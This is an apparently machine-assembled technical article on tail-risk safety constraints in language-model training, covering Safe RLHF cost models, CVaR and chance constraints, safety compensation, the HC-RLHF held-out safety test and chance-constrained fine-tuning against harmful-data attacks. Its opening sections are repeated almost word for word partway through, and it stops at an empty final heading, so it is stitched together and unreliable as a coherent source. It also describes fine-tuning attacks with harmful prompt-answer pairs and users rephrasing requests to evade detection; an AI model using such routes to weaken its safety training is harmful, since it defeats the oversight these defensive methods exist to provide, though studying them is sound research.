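# Tail-risk safety guarantees for language models: how errors in the learned cost model and adversarial prompts weaken them

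## How a limit on harm is written into language-model training

A tail-risk safety guarantee for a language model is a mathematical bound on how often, or how severely, the model's worst answers do harm. It is stricter than an older kind of bound that covers only the average answer. Training methods that use either kind of bound try to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its harmfulness under a limit. In most of these methods, a second, learned model measures harm.

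### Two scores for every answer

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ and samples a response from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy. Training changes the policy by shifting probability from some responses to others.

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to decide how to change a model's behavior. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training then increases the average reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, which measures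 how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage.

A single reward causes problems when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer would be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so an annotator who must give one overall ranking has to decide how to weigh the two. The researchers instead asked crowdworkers for two separate rankings. Agreement between workers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single combined ranking. Separate rankings therefore improved agreement, but the harm score is still trained on data with a good deal of disagreement.

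The helpfulness rankings train a reward model as before. The harm rankings train a cost model, $\hat c(x,y)$, whose output is higher for more harmful responses. Annotators also gave each response a label: safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories (hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and so on), and harmful otherwise. The training loss uses both kinds of information:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat c)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat c(x,y_w)-\hat c(x,y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\hat c(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l\hat c(x,y_l))\big]$$

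Here $y_w$ is the response that annotators ranked as *more* harmful. The $w$ stands for "win", but in most of the literature the winner is the better answer. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one.

The pairwise comparison term is small when the more harmful response scores well above the other. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, and comparisons alone cannot determine which scores mean "harmful". The label term fixes the zero point. A response with a score of +2 adds about 0.13 to the loss if annotators labelled it harmful and about 2.13 if they labelled it harmless, so training pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below. Dai and colleagues interpret this as comparing each response with an imaginary one that sits exactly on the boundary and has a score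 of 0. A later paper, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025), omits the label term and fits the cost model to comparisons only, yet still sets the limit at zero.

This loss puts the score on a log-odds scale, so +2 means a modelled probability of 88% that the response is harmful, and +10 means more than 99.99%. The comparison term also trains the score to rank responses by severity, but a +10 response is not necessarily five times as harmful as a +2 response. Averaging the scores nevertheless treats them as amounts of harm.

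### The Safe RLHF problem

Dai and colleagues began by requiring the policy to maximize reward subject to $\hat c(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt and every response it might produce. They dropped this requirement because guaranteeing safety for all potential responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies safety tuning that makes harmful responses less likely but leaves every response the original model could give possible. Taken literally, a limit on every possible response fails if even one harmful response keeps a probability of one in a billion.

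So they relaxed the requirement to an average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat c(x,y)\big]\le\tau$$

$D$ is the training prompt distribution, the population from which training draws its prompts, and $\tau$ is the threshold. (The KL penalty is still there; I omit it from the formulas for readability.)

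## How a limit on harm is written into language-model training

A tail-risk safety guarantee for a language model is a mathematical bound on how often the model's worst answers do harm, or on how much harm they do. It is stricter than an older kind of bound that covers only the average answer. Both kinds are used in training methods designed to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its harmfulness below a limit. In most of these methods, a second, learned model measures harm.

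### Two scores for every answer

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ and samples a response from those probabilities. In reinforcement-learning terms, $\pi$ is the model's policy, and training changes it by shifting probability from some responses to others.

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to decide how to change a language model's response probabilities. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to give the preferred response the higher number. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The language model is then trained to raise the average reward minus a penalty for KL divergence,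 which measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model (usually the same model before this stage).

Using a single reward causes problems when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so an annotator who must give one overall ranking has to decide how to weigh the two. The researchers instead asked crowdworkers to rank helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement between workers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single combined ranking. The data used to train the harm score therefore still contains considerable disagreement.

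The helpfulness rankings train a reward model as before. The harm rankings train a cost model, $\hat c(x,y)$, whose output is higher for more harmful responses. Annotators also gave each response a label: safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories (hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and so on), and harmful otherwise. The training loss uses both kinds of information:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat c)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat c(x,y_w)-\hat c(x,y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,\hat c(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l\,\hat c(x,y_l))\big]$$

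Here $y_w$ is the response that annotators ranked as *more* harmful, although $w$ stands for "win" and in most of the literature the winner is the better answer. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one.

The pairwise comparison term is small when the more harmful response scores well above the other, but it constrains only the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the term unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot settle which scores mean "harmful". The label term fixes the zero point. A response with a score of +2 adds about 0.13 to the loss if annotators labelled it harmful and about 2.13 if they labelled it harmless, so training pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below. Dai and colleagues interpret the label term as comparing each response with an imaginary one that has a score of 0, exactly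 on the boundary. A later paper, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025), describes a cost loss that uses only comparisons, but still sets the limit at zero.

The loss puts the score on a log-odds scale. A score of +2 corresponds to a modelled probability of 88% that the response lies on the harmful side of the boundary, and +10 to more than 99.99%. The comparison term also makes the scores reflect rankings of severity, but the loss does not make a score of +10 mean five times as much harm as a score of +2. A formula that averages these scores still treats them as amounts of harm.

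### The Safe RLHF problem

Dai and colleagues began with the goal of maximizing reward subject to $\hat c(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt and every response the policy might produce. They relaxed this constraint because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee safety for all potential responses. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies safety tuning that lowers the probability of harmful responses without bringing it to zero, so every response the original model could give remains possible. A limit on every possible response is then violated even if the only harmful response left has a probability of one in a billion.

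The relaxed problem limits an average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat c(x,y)\big]\le\tau$$

$D$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\tau$ is the threshold. A KL penalty applies here too. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, with $\tau$ set to 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. Nearly three years later, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from this problem.

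To solve it, they fold the constraint into the objective with a weight $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat c(x,y)]-\tau\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The policy produces a batch of responses, both models score them, and an update shifts probability towards responses with a high value of $r-\lambda\hat c$. The algorithm then compares a running average of the cost with the threshold and adjusts the weight:

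$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+a\,\lambda_k\,(\text{average cost}-\tau)$$

The first round started with $\lambda=1$ and a learning rate $a$ of 0.01. At those values, an average cost 5 points above the threshold raises $\lambda$ to about 1.05 in one step, and an average 5 points below lowers it to about 0.95. The penalty therefore keeps increasing while the policy exceeds the limit and decreases once the policy meets it.

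The obvious alternative is a fixed weight on cost, and Dai and colleagues tried seven, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones (1 and 2) did worse than the moving multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. Over all three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. This drop cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also added newly collected preference data and, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had written to attack the model.

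### Four kinds of limit

Let $C$ be the cost of a response sampled from the policy for a prompt drawn from $D$. The mean is only one way to summarise the distribution of $C$, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who use the same quantity in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that it misses rare catastrophic answers. Each limit below constrains a different feature of this distribution.

The expected-cost constraint is the one in Safe RLHF:

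$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le\tau$$

A chance constraint caps the share of cases that go over the threshold, and ignores by how much they do so:

$$P(C>\tau)\le\alpha$$

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use nearly this form and point out its link to value at risk. The value at risk at level $\beta$, or $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(C)$, is the smallest $z$ such that at least a share $\beta$ of cases have cost $z$ or less. Limiting the share of cases with cost above $\tau$ to at most $\alpha$ is the same as requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\alpha}(C)\le\tau$. The limit can also apply to quantities other than a learned cost. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, put a chance constraint on how much the probability of a known safe response falls after further fine-tuning.

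Conditional value at risk, CVaR, brings severity back in. At level $\beta$ it is the average cost of the worst $1-\beta$ share of cases, and the constraint caps that average:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}\le\tau$$

An optimizer can work on this minimisation directly, because it can adjust $\nu$ alongside the policy. Conventions vary between papers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies CVaR to rewards, so the bad tail is the low one, and its parameter $\alpha$ is the share of cases in that tail. A level of 0.9 on costs corresponds to $\alpha=0.1$ in that paper.

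A per-prompt bound does no averaging across prompts. In its milder form the mean cost of the responses to each prompt must stay below the threshold, and in its strictest form every response must:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat c(x,y)]\le\tau\ \text{ for every }x,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat c(x,y)\le\tau\ \text{ for every }x\text{ and }y$$

The strictest form is the requirement that Dai and colleagues started from.

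For example, a model might give one fixed response to each of 100 equally likely prompts. The cost model assigns −2 to 90 of the responses and +10 to the other 10. With the threshold set at 0, a response is over the limit exactly when the cost model rates it as harmful.

| Limit | Value in the example | Result at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8 | Met |
| Chance | 10% of prompts above 0 | Met if α = 0.10, broken if α = 0.05 |
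| CVaR at level 0.9 | +10 | Broken |
| Per-prompt | +10 on ten prompts | Broken |

The CVaR at level 0.9 is 10 in this example, but a common verbal definition gives −0.8. That definition, which Chow and colleagues also give for continuous costs, averages all costs at or above the value at risk. Exactly 90% of the prompts cost −2 or less, so the value at risk is −2 and the average includes every prompt, which makes it the plain mean. The formula gives the correct value. With $\nu=-2$ it comes to $-2+10\times(0.1\times 12)=10$, and no other $\nu$ gives a lower value. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that competing definitions of this measure agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. Any finite test set has jumps, so code that implements the verbal definition can understate a bad tail.

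The chance constraint does not account for how severe the harm is. If the ten harmful responses cost +100 each, the share of harmful responses is still 10% and the constraint still passes at $\alpha=0.10$, while CVaR rises to +100 and the mean to +8.2. If they cost +1 each, the share is again 10%. The level of the CVaR constraint matters as much as its threshold. At level 0.8, the worst 20 prompts consist of ten at +10 and ten at −2, and average +4. At level 0.4, the worst 60 average exactly 0, and the constraint passes. Chittepu and colleagues describe the mean and CVaR as weightings of the same ordered list of costs, where the mean weights all costs equally and CVaR puts all its weight on the highest ones.

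Some of the limits imply others. A model that meets the strictest per-prompt bound also meets all the others at the same threshold. A CVaR limit at level $1-\alpha$ implies the chance constraint with share $\alpha$ because, as Rockafellar and Uryasev observe in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, a low CVaR necessarily comes with a low value at risk. The CVaR limit also implies the expected-cost limit, because the average of the worst cases is never below the average of all cases. Neither the expected-cost limit nor the chance constraint implies the other.

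### Safety compensation

The example passes the expected-cost limit because the 90 harmless answers contribute −180 in total, which outweighs the +100 from the 10 harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) named this effect "safety compensation". The paper's example has two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0 even though half the answers are harmful.

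If harmless answers cost $-a$ and harmful ones cost $+b$, a limit of 0 on the mean allows a harmful share of up to $a/(a+b)$. With the costs of the 100-prompt example, that share is one in six, so six more prompts could turn harmful without the mean exceeding the limit. If training then lowered the score of harmless answers from −2 to −5, users would be no safer, but the limit would allow 33 harmful answers in 100. A threshold of −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, would cut that to 13.

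The problem is worse when costs can be negative. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that even a quantity that is never negative can have a mean of at most $\mu$ while a share $\alpha$ of cases exceeds $\tau$, provided $\alpha\tau<\mu$. Markov's inequality still limits that share. For example, if the mean is at most 0.5, no more than 10% of cases can reach 5. This limit doesn't apply to Safe RLHF's scores because they can be negative, and sufficiently negative scores on harmless answers can offset almost any share of harmful ones.

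The multiplier does not correct for this. In the 100-prompt example, the average is 0.8 below the limit, so each update lowers $\lambda$, and with it the penalty on the ten harmful answers. If a full answer to a dangerous request earns more reward than a refusal, the shrinking penalty does less and less to offset that advantage. But the penalty shrinks gradually, and while it lasts it still pushes every answer towards a lower cost, so the constraint permits compensation but does not make it inevitable.

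Experiments show both outcomes. Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although the cost model scored nearly half of its answers as unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make the model safer, while training that penalised only positive costs reduced the number of unsafe answers. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. The model they chose as best had a cost of −0.58 ± 16.70 against a limit of 0. They do not report what share of its responses scored above zero, but the spread is far larger than the margin. On the same test, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF had a cost of −11.64 ± 10.14, much further below the limit than required, and its reward was much lower.

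### What every formula takes as given

Moving from the mean to a chance constraint, to CVaR or to a per-prompt bound progressively limits how much low costs can offset high ones. All four formulas constrain the same $C$, the score $\hat c$ evaluated on prompts from $D$, so switching between them changes neither $\hat c$ nor $D$.

The score stands in for true harm, $c^*$, the harm that careful human judgement would assign. Du and colleagues assume that $c^*$ is an unknown cost function governing how annotators compare responses, and they state the expected-cost limit in terms of it. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, similarly state their limit in terms of a latent safety function. Dai and colleagues state theirs in terms of the learned score, the only one of the two that can be computed during training. If two of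 the 90 answers scoring −2 are in fact harmful, the true share of harmful answers is 12%, but every entry in the table above stays the same.

The prompt distribution is also a choice. For Dai and colleagues, $D$ is the mix of prompts used in the reinforcement-learning phase. At the start of each round, they changed the mix of prompts unrelated to safety, safety-related prompts that the model already handled, safety-related prompts that it did not, and, later, attack prompts. A threshold of −3 therefore limits the average over a different set of prompts in the second round than in the third. Users send a different mix again. If 20% of their prompts are the kind that draws a harmful answer, rather than 10%, the same model with the same cost model averages +0.4 and breaks the limit that it met in training. The per-prompt bound is less sensitive to such changes in proportion, but it still covers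 only the prompts that $D$ can produce.

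## What the published proofs establish and what they assume

Writing a limit into a training problem does not guarantee that the trained model meets it. Training uses small batches and replaces formulas that are hard to optimize with smooth approximations, so a theorem about the problem may not hold for the trained model. Of the seven methods below, only HC-RLHF tests the finished model on fresh data and attaches a probability to the result, but it tests the mean cost rather than the tail. For the methods that target the tail, the published theorems concern the optimization problem, and only experiments can show how close training comes to solving it.

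### HC-RLHF: a test on held-out prompts

Safe RLHF moves its multiplier until the average cost of recent batches falls below the threshold, with no statement about how likely the final model is to respect the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, supply one. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a template for learning algorithms that must satisfy

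$$\Pr\big(g(\mathrm{alg}(S))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $S$ is the random sample of prompts the algorithm receives, $\mathrm{alg}(S)$ is the model it returns, and $g$ is positive when that model breaks its limit. The user chooses $\delta$, the confidence failure rate. In HC-RLHF, $g$ is the mean learned cost minus the threshold, $\mathbb{E}[\hat c(x,y)]-\tau$, so the limit is the expected-cost constraint of Safe RLHF.

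The algorithm first splits the prompts into a training part and a safety part. On the training part it maximizes reward under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\text{mean cost}+K(\delta)\times\text{standard deviation of cost}\ \le\ \tau,\qquad K(\delta)=\frac{4\,t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt n}$$

$B$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of prompts in the safety part, and $t_{1-\delta,k}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. Training evaluates the model on the same prompts repeatedly, so the model can look safer on them than it is, and the extra margin compensates for this. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

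Then comes the safety test. The trained model answers the $n$ prompts that it has not seen, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the mean:

$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of the scores and $s$ their standard deviation. If $U\le 0$, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

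The algorithm fails only if it returns a model whose $g$ is above 0. It returns a model only when $U\le 0$, so in every failure the true value of $g$ exceeds its upper bound $U$. The t-test ensures that this happens with probability at most $\delta$. This proof depends on the split, which keeps the safety prompts out of model selection so that their scores are an unbiased sample of the chosen model's costs.

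The published test compares the raw scores with 0 and leaves out $\tau$, while the proof treats those scores as estimates of $\mathbb{E}[\hat c]-\tau$. The two agree only at $\tau=0$. With a threshold of −9, the published test would pass a model with a mean cost of −1, which is above the threshold. Subtracting $\tau$ from each score fixes the problem.

The t-test is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which the theorem assumes. For large samples the central limit theorem makes this a reasonable approximation, though it can be poor when the costs have heavy tails. Suppose one answer in 10,000 had a cost of 100,000. A sample of 4,000 would contain no such answer about two times in three, and the test would then miss a contribution of +10 to the mean. Cost-model scores are rarely that large. If none exceeds 100, answers that rare move the mean by only about 0.01, so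 the normality assumption is probably not the main weakness here. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs bounded scores but no normality. For 4,000 scores between −20 and +20 and $\delta=0.1$, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.68 to the average, whereas the t-test adds 0.20 if the standard deviation is 10.

The lack of a fixed zero point is more serious. HC-RLHF drops the label term that fixes zero in Safe RLHF and keeps only the comparisons, so its scores can shift by any constant, even a different one for each prompt. A model can therefore pass or fail the test because of a shift that no human judgement determined. The theorem is still correct for the scores as they stand, but a certificate that the mean is below 0 no longer means that it is on the safe side of a boundary that annotators set.

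### What a δ of 0.1 covers

Here $\delta=0.1$ is the probability, before anyone draws the data, that the procedure returns a model whose mean cost is over the limit. It does not mean that at most 10% of the model's answers are harmful.

In the earlier example, 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +10, which gives a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 3.6. If 4,000 safety prompts reproduce those figures, $U$ is −0.73 and the model passes. Tightening $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises $U$ only to −0.62, so the model still passes, now with 99.9% confidence, although one answer in ten scores as harmful. More data would increase the confidence further without changing that share.

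The theorem bounds the probability that a model is over the limit *and* passes, but $\delta$ does not limit the share of bad models among those that pass. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, up to 10% of them could pass, and every certified model would be bad. Repeated attempts increase the risk of ending up with a bad model, to as much as 65% for a developer who runs the procedure up to ten times with fresh safety prompts and keeps the first model that passes. Reusing the same safety prompts for each attempt would break the independence that the proof requires.

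"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition. In practice, someone who gets this result may return to the base model, as Chittepu and colleagues suggest, but the theorem does not guarantee that the base model is safe.

The same method can also be applied to the tail. To test a chance constraint, a developer could replace each score with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. These values lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without further assumptions. With 4,000 prompts and $\delta=0.1$, it adds 1.7 percentage points to the observed share of answers over the threshold, so a model with a share of 3.3% would qualify for a certified limit of 5%. This would provide a tail guarantee on the learned score using the same 4,000 prompts.

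### How far the experiments test the guarantee

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from their data, and they measured the resulting model's mean cost on a large held-out set. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on mean cost.

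Zero failures in 30 independent trials would rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But the resampled datasets overlap, so the trials are not fully independent and the true upper limit is probably higher. Every candidate in the experiment was also already safe by the cost model's scores, so the failure rate would have been zero even without the safety test.

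The pessimistic constraint probably explains this. With a batch of 128 responses and 4,000 safety prompts, $K(\delta)$ is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, training must bring the mean cost down to about −5, while the safety test requires only −0.2. Unsafe candidates would be rare with such a large margin. A more informative experiment would shrink the margin until some candidates are unsafe, then count how many of those the test rejects.

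A further experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and a safety set of 4,000, with one run at each of five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). On the held-out data, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF met the first three and missed −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per threshold cannot establish a failure rate. Training with a margin would be expected to produce this pattern, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with a threshold set a few points lower.

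GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, also compared the harmlessness of the two LLaMA models' answers to 100 unseen prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF answer less harmful on 46 prompts and the Safe RLHF answer less harmful on 29, with 25 ties. With so few prompts, the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training and safety prompts. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption and note that it can fail if harmful prompts that were rare in training become common, or if users rephrase requests to evade detection.

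### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab instead consider a developer who wants to fine-tune an aligned model on a new task, which can damage its safety behaviour even if the new data is harmless. They prove that low mean damage can hide frequent large failures by giving an example where damage is slightly above $\tau$ in a share $\alpha$ of cases and zero in the rest, so the mean stays near $\alpha\tau$.

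No cost model appears in their constraint. The developer supplies a safety dataset of prompts $x_i$, each with one acceptable answer $y_i$, and the method tracks how much less likely that answer has become:

$$\Delta_i=\log\pi_{0}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. The chance constraint is that at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples may have $\Delta_i>\tau$. In the main experiments $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, so the probability of the reference answer may fall by more than about a tenth on no more than 5% of examples.

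This score avoids the errors of a cost model but measures harm less directly. A 50-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a total probability of about one in a quadrillion, so holding that figure constant still lets nearly all of the model's probability shift, including towards harmful answers. Conversely, a model that starts to refuse in different words violates the constraint without becoming any less safe. The score is useful only to the extent that a drop in the probability of the reference answers correlates with a loss of safety in general, which is an empirical question.

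A count of violations jumps from one value to another as the model changes, and gradient methods need something smooth. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a function that is never smaller than it, known as a majorizer. In their experiments this is a ramp with slope $\beta$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big)\ \le\ \alpha$$

Any example over the threshold contributes at least 1 to the sum, so a model that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint on the same examples.

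Their settings simplify the formula a great deal. With $\beta=10$ and $\tau=0.1$, the expression $1+10(\Delta_i-0.1)$ is just $10\Delta_i$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\Delta_i,0)\ \le\ 0.005$$

So the method limits the average of the positive damage. The chance constraint follows from Markov's inequality, since a non-negative quantity with a mean of 0.005 can exceed 0.1 in at most 5% of cases. This does not contradict their criticism of averages, because the two-valued example requires a limit on the mean that is larger than $\alpha\tau$, and here the limit equals $\alpha\tau$. Examples on which the model improves count as zero, so they cannot offset damage on the others.

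The ramp condition is also stronger than the chance constraint it replaces. If 1% of examples each lost a full unit of log-probability and the rest lost nothing, the chance constraint would easily hold, but the average damage would be 0.01, twice what the ramp allows. Setting $\nu=0$ in the CVaR formula from the previous section gives the average positive damage divided by 0.05, so any model that satisfies the ramp has a CVaR at level 0.95 of at most 0.1. The ramp therefore limits the average damage in the worst 5% of examples as well as the number of badly damaged examples.

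To stay within the limit during training, the method corrects each update. Let $L$ be the loss on the new task and $g$ the left side of the ramp condition minus $\alpha$, which is at most 0 when the model complies. The ordinary update moves the parameters along $-\nabla L$. The method looks for the closest direction $d$ that satisfies

$$\nabla g^{\top}d\ \le\ -\kappa g$$

where $\kappa>0$ sets how quickly the model may approach the boundary. If the ordinary direction already complies, nothing changes. If it does not, the solution is

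$$d=-\nabla L-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\kappa g-\nabla g^{\top}\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^{2}}$$

which takes away just enough of the harmful component. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate. To a first approximation, a single step can then use up all the remaining slack but go no further, and a model that is over the limit must return to it in one step. Training begins with $\Delta_i=0$ on every example, so it starts inside the limit.

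In continuous time and with exact gradients, a model that starts out satisfying the constraint continues to satisfy it. Actual training takes finite steps and estimates both $g$ and its gradient from a small batch of safety examples. The paper acknowledges that sampling noise can then cause violations, and proposes adding a constant buffer to $g$ to make them less likely. The constraint also covers only the 5,000 examples in the safety dataset. No theorem extends it to new prompts, whereas HC-RLHF uses a held-out test to do so for its constraint on the mean cost.

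To stress-test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three aligned models on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful prompt-answer pairs. They then gave each model 700 held-out harmful prompts and measured the share of answers that a moderation classifier assigned a harm probability above 0.4. The figures below are for sentiment classification.

| Model | Aligned, before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
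|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept the share of flagged answers at its starting level on all three models, which is good evidence that the likelihood of reference answers reflects some aspect of safety. When the attack grew from 5% to 50% harmful pairs in the fine-tuning data, the share for the smaller Qwen model rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, compared with a rise from 42.5% to 54.6% without protection.

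But a limit on how much a model can deteriorate leaves its original faults in place. The protected Llama model still gave flagged answers to more than three quarters of the harmful prompts. Its alignment stage, which trained it on answers labelled safe, had raised that share from 55.3% to 78.6%.

The upper tail also looks less secure than the share above 0.4 does. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.781 before fine-tuning to between 0.822 and 0.857 after constrained fine-tuning, depending on the task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it more, to between 0.885 and 0.947. Results vary enough between random seeds that part of the smaller rise may be noise. Still, the 90th percentile is closer than the share above 0.4 to what a tail constraint is meant to control. The main results do not include the share of safety examples with $\Delta_i$ above 0.1,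 the one quantity the constraint limits directly.

The constraint reduced accuracy gains on harder tasks. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 17.0% to 26.7% with the constraint and to 63.3% without it. Two other defences, SafeLoRA and AsFT, kept harm about as low on this task but left accuracy below 14%.

### CVaR without a limit

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, share the complaint that good scores can offset bad ones under an expected-cost constraint. Their remedy, RA-RLHF, has no constraint at all. It has a single reward, which is high for positive or non-toxic text, and it maximizes the average reward of the worst share $\alpha$ of outputs:

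$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid R\le q_\alpha(R)\big]$$

where $q_\alpha(R)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the reward. This is CVaR applied to the low end of a reward instead of the high end of a cost.

In each iteration, the model completes a batch of prompts. The algorithm first updates on the full batch, then gradually narrows the updates to the share $\alpha$ of completions with the lowest returns, because a model trained only on its failures may never learn to succeed. The standard gradient for CVaR uses the difference between each of those returns and the quantile. RA-RLHF instead runs PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, on the selected completions, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

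The method is a way to reduce tail risk, but it does not guarantee a limit on that risk because it has no threshold, confidence level or theorem about the final model. Its tail is also wide. Chaudhary and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.4 in sensitivity tests. Even at 0.2, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs makes up only 0.5% of the tail, and hundreds of mildly bad outputs can easily outweigh it.

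GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was tested on finishing film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, RA-RLHF reached an average sentiment score of −0.44, against −1.16 for ordinary RLHF and −2.47 for supervised fine-tuning. Results varied widely across three training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37 for the two reinforcement-learning methods. Two toxicity tasks showed smaller but steadier gains, and the larger GPT-J improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. These scores are averages over difficult prompts, selected by the prompt's own score, whereas training targets the average of the worst outputs. A model could therefore improve on difficult prompts on average while a few of its outputs got worse.

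### Risk at every token

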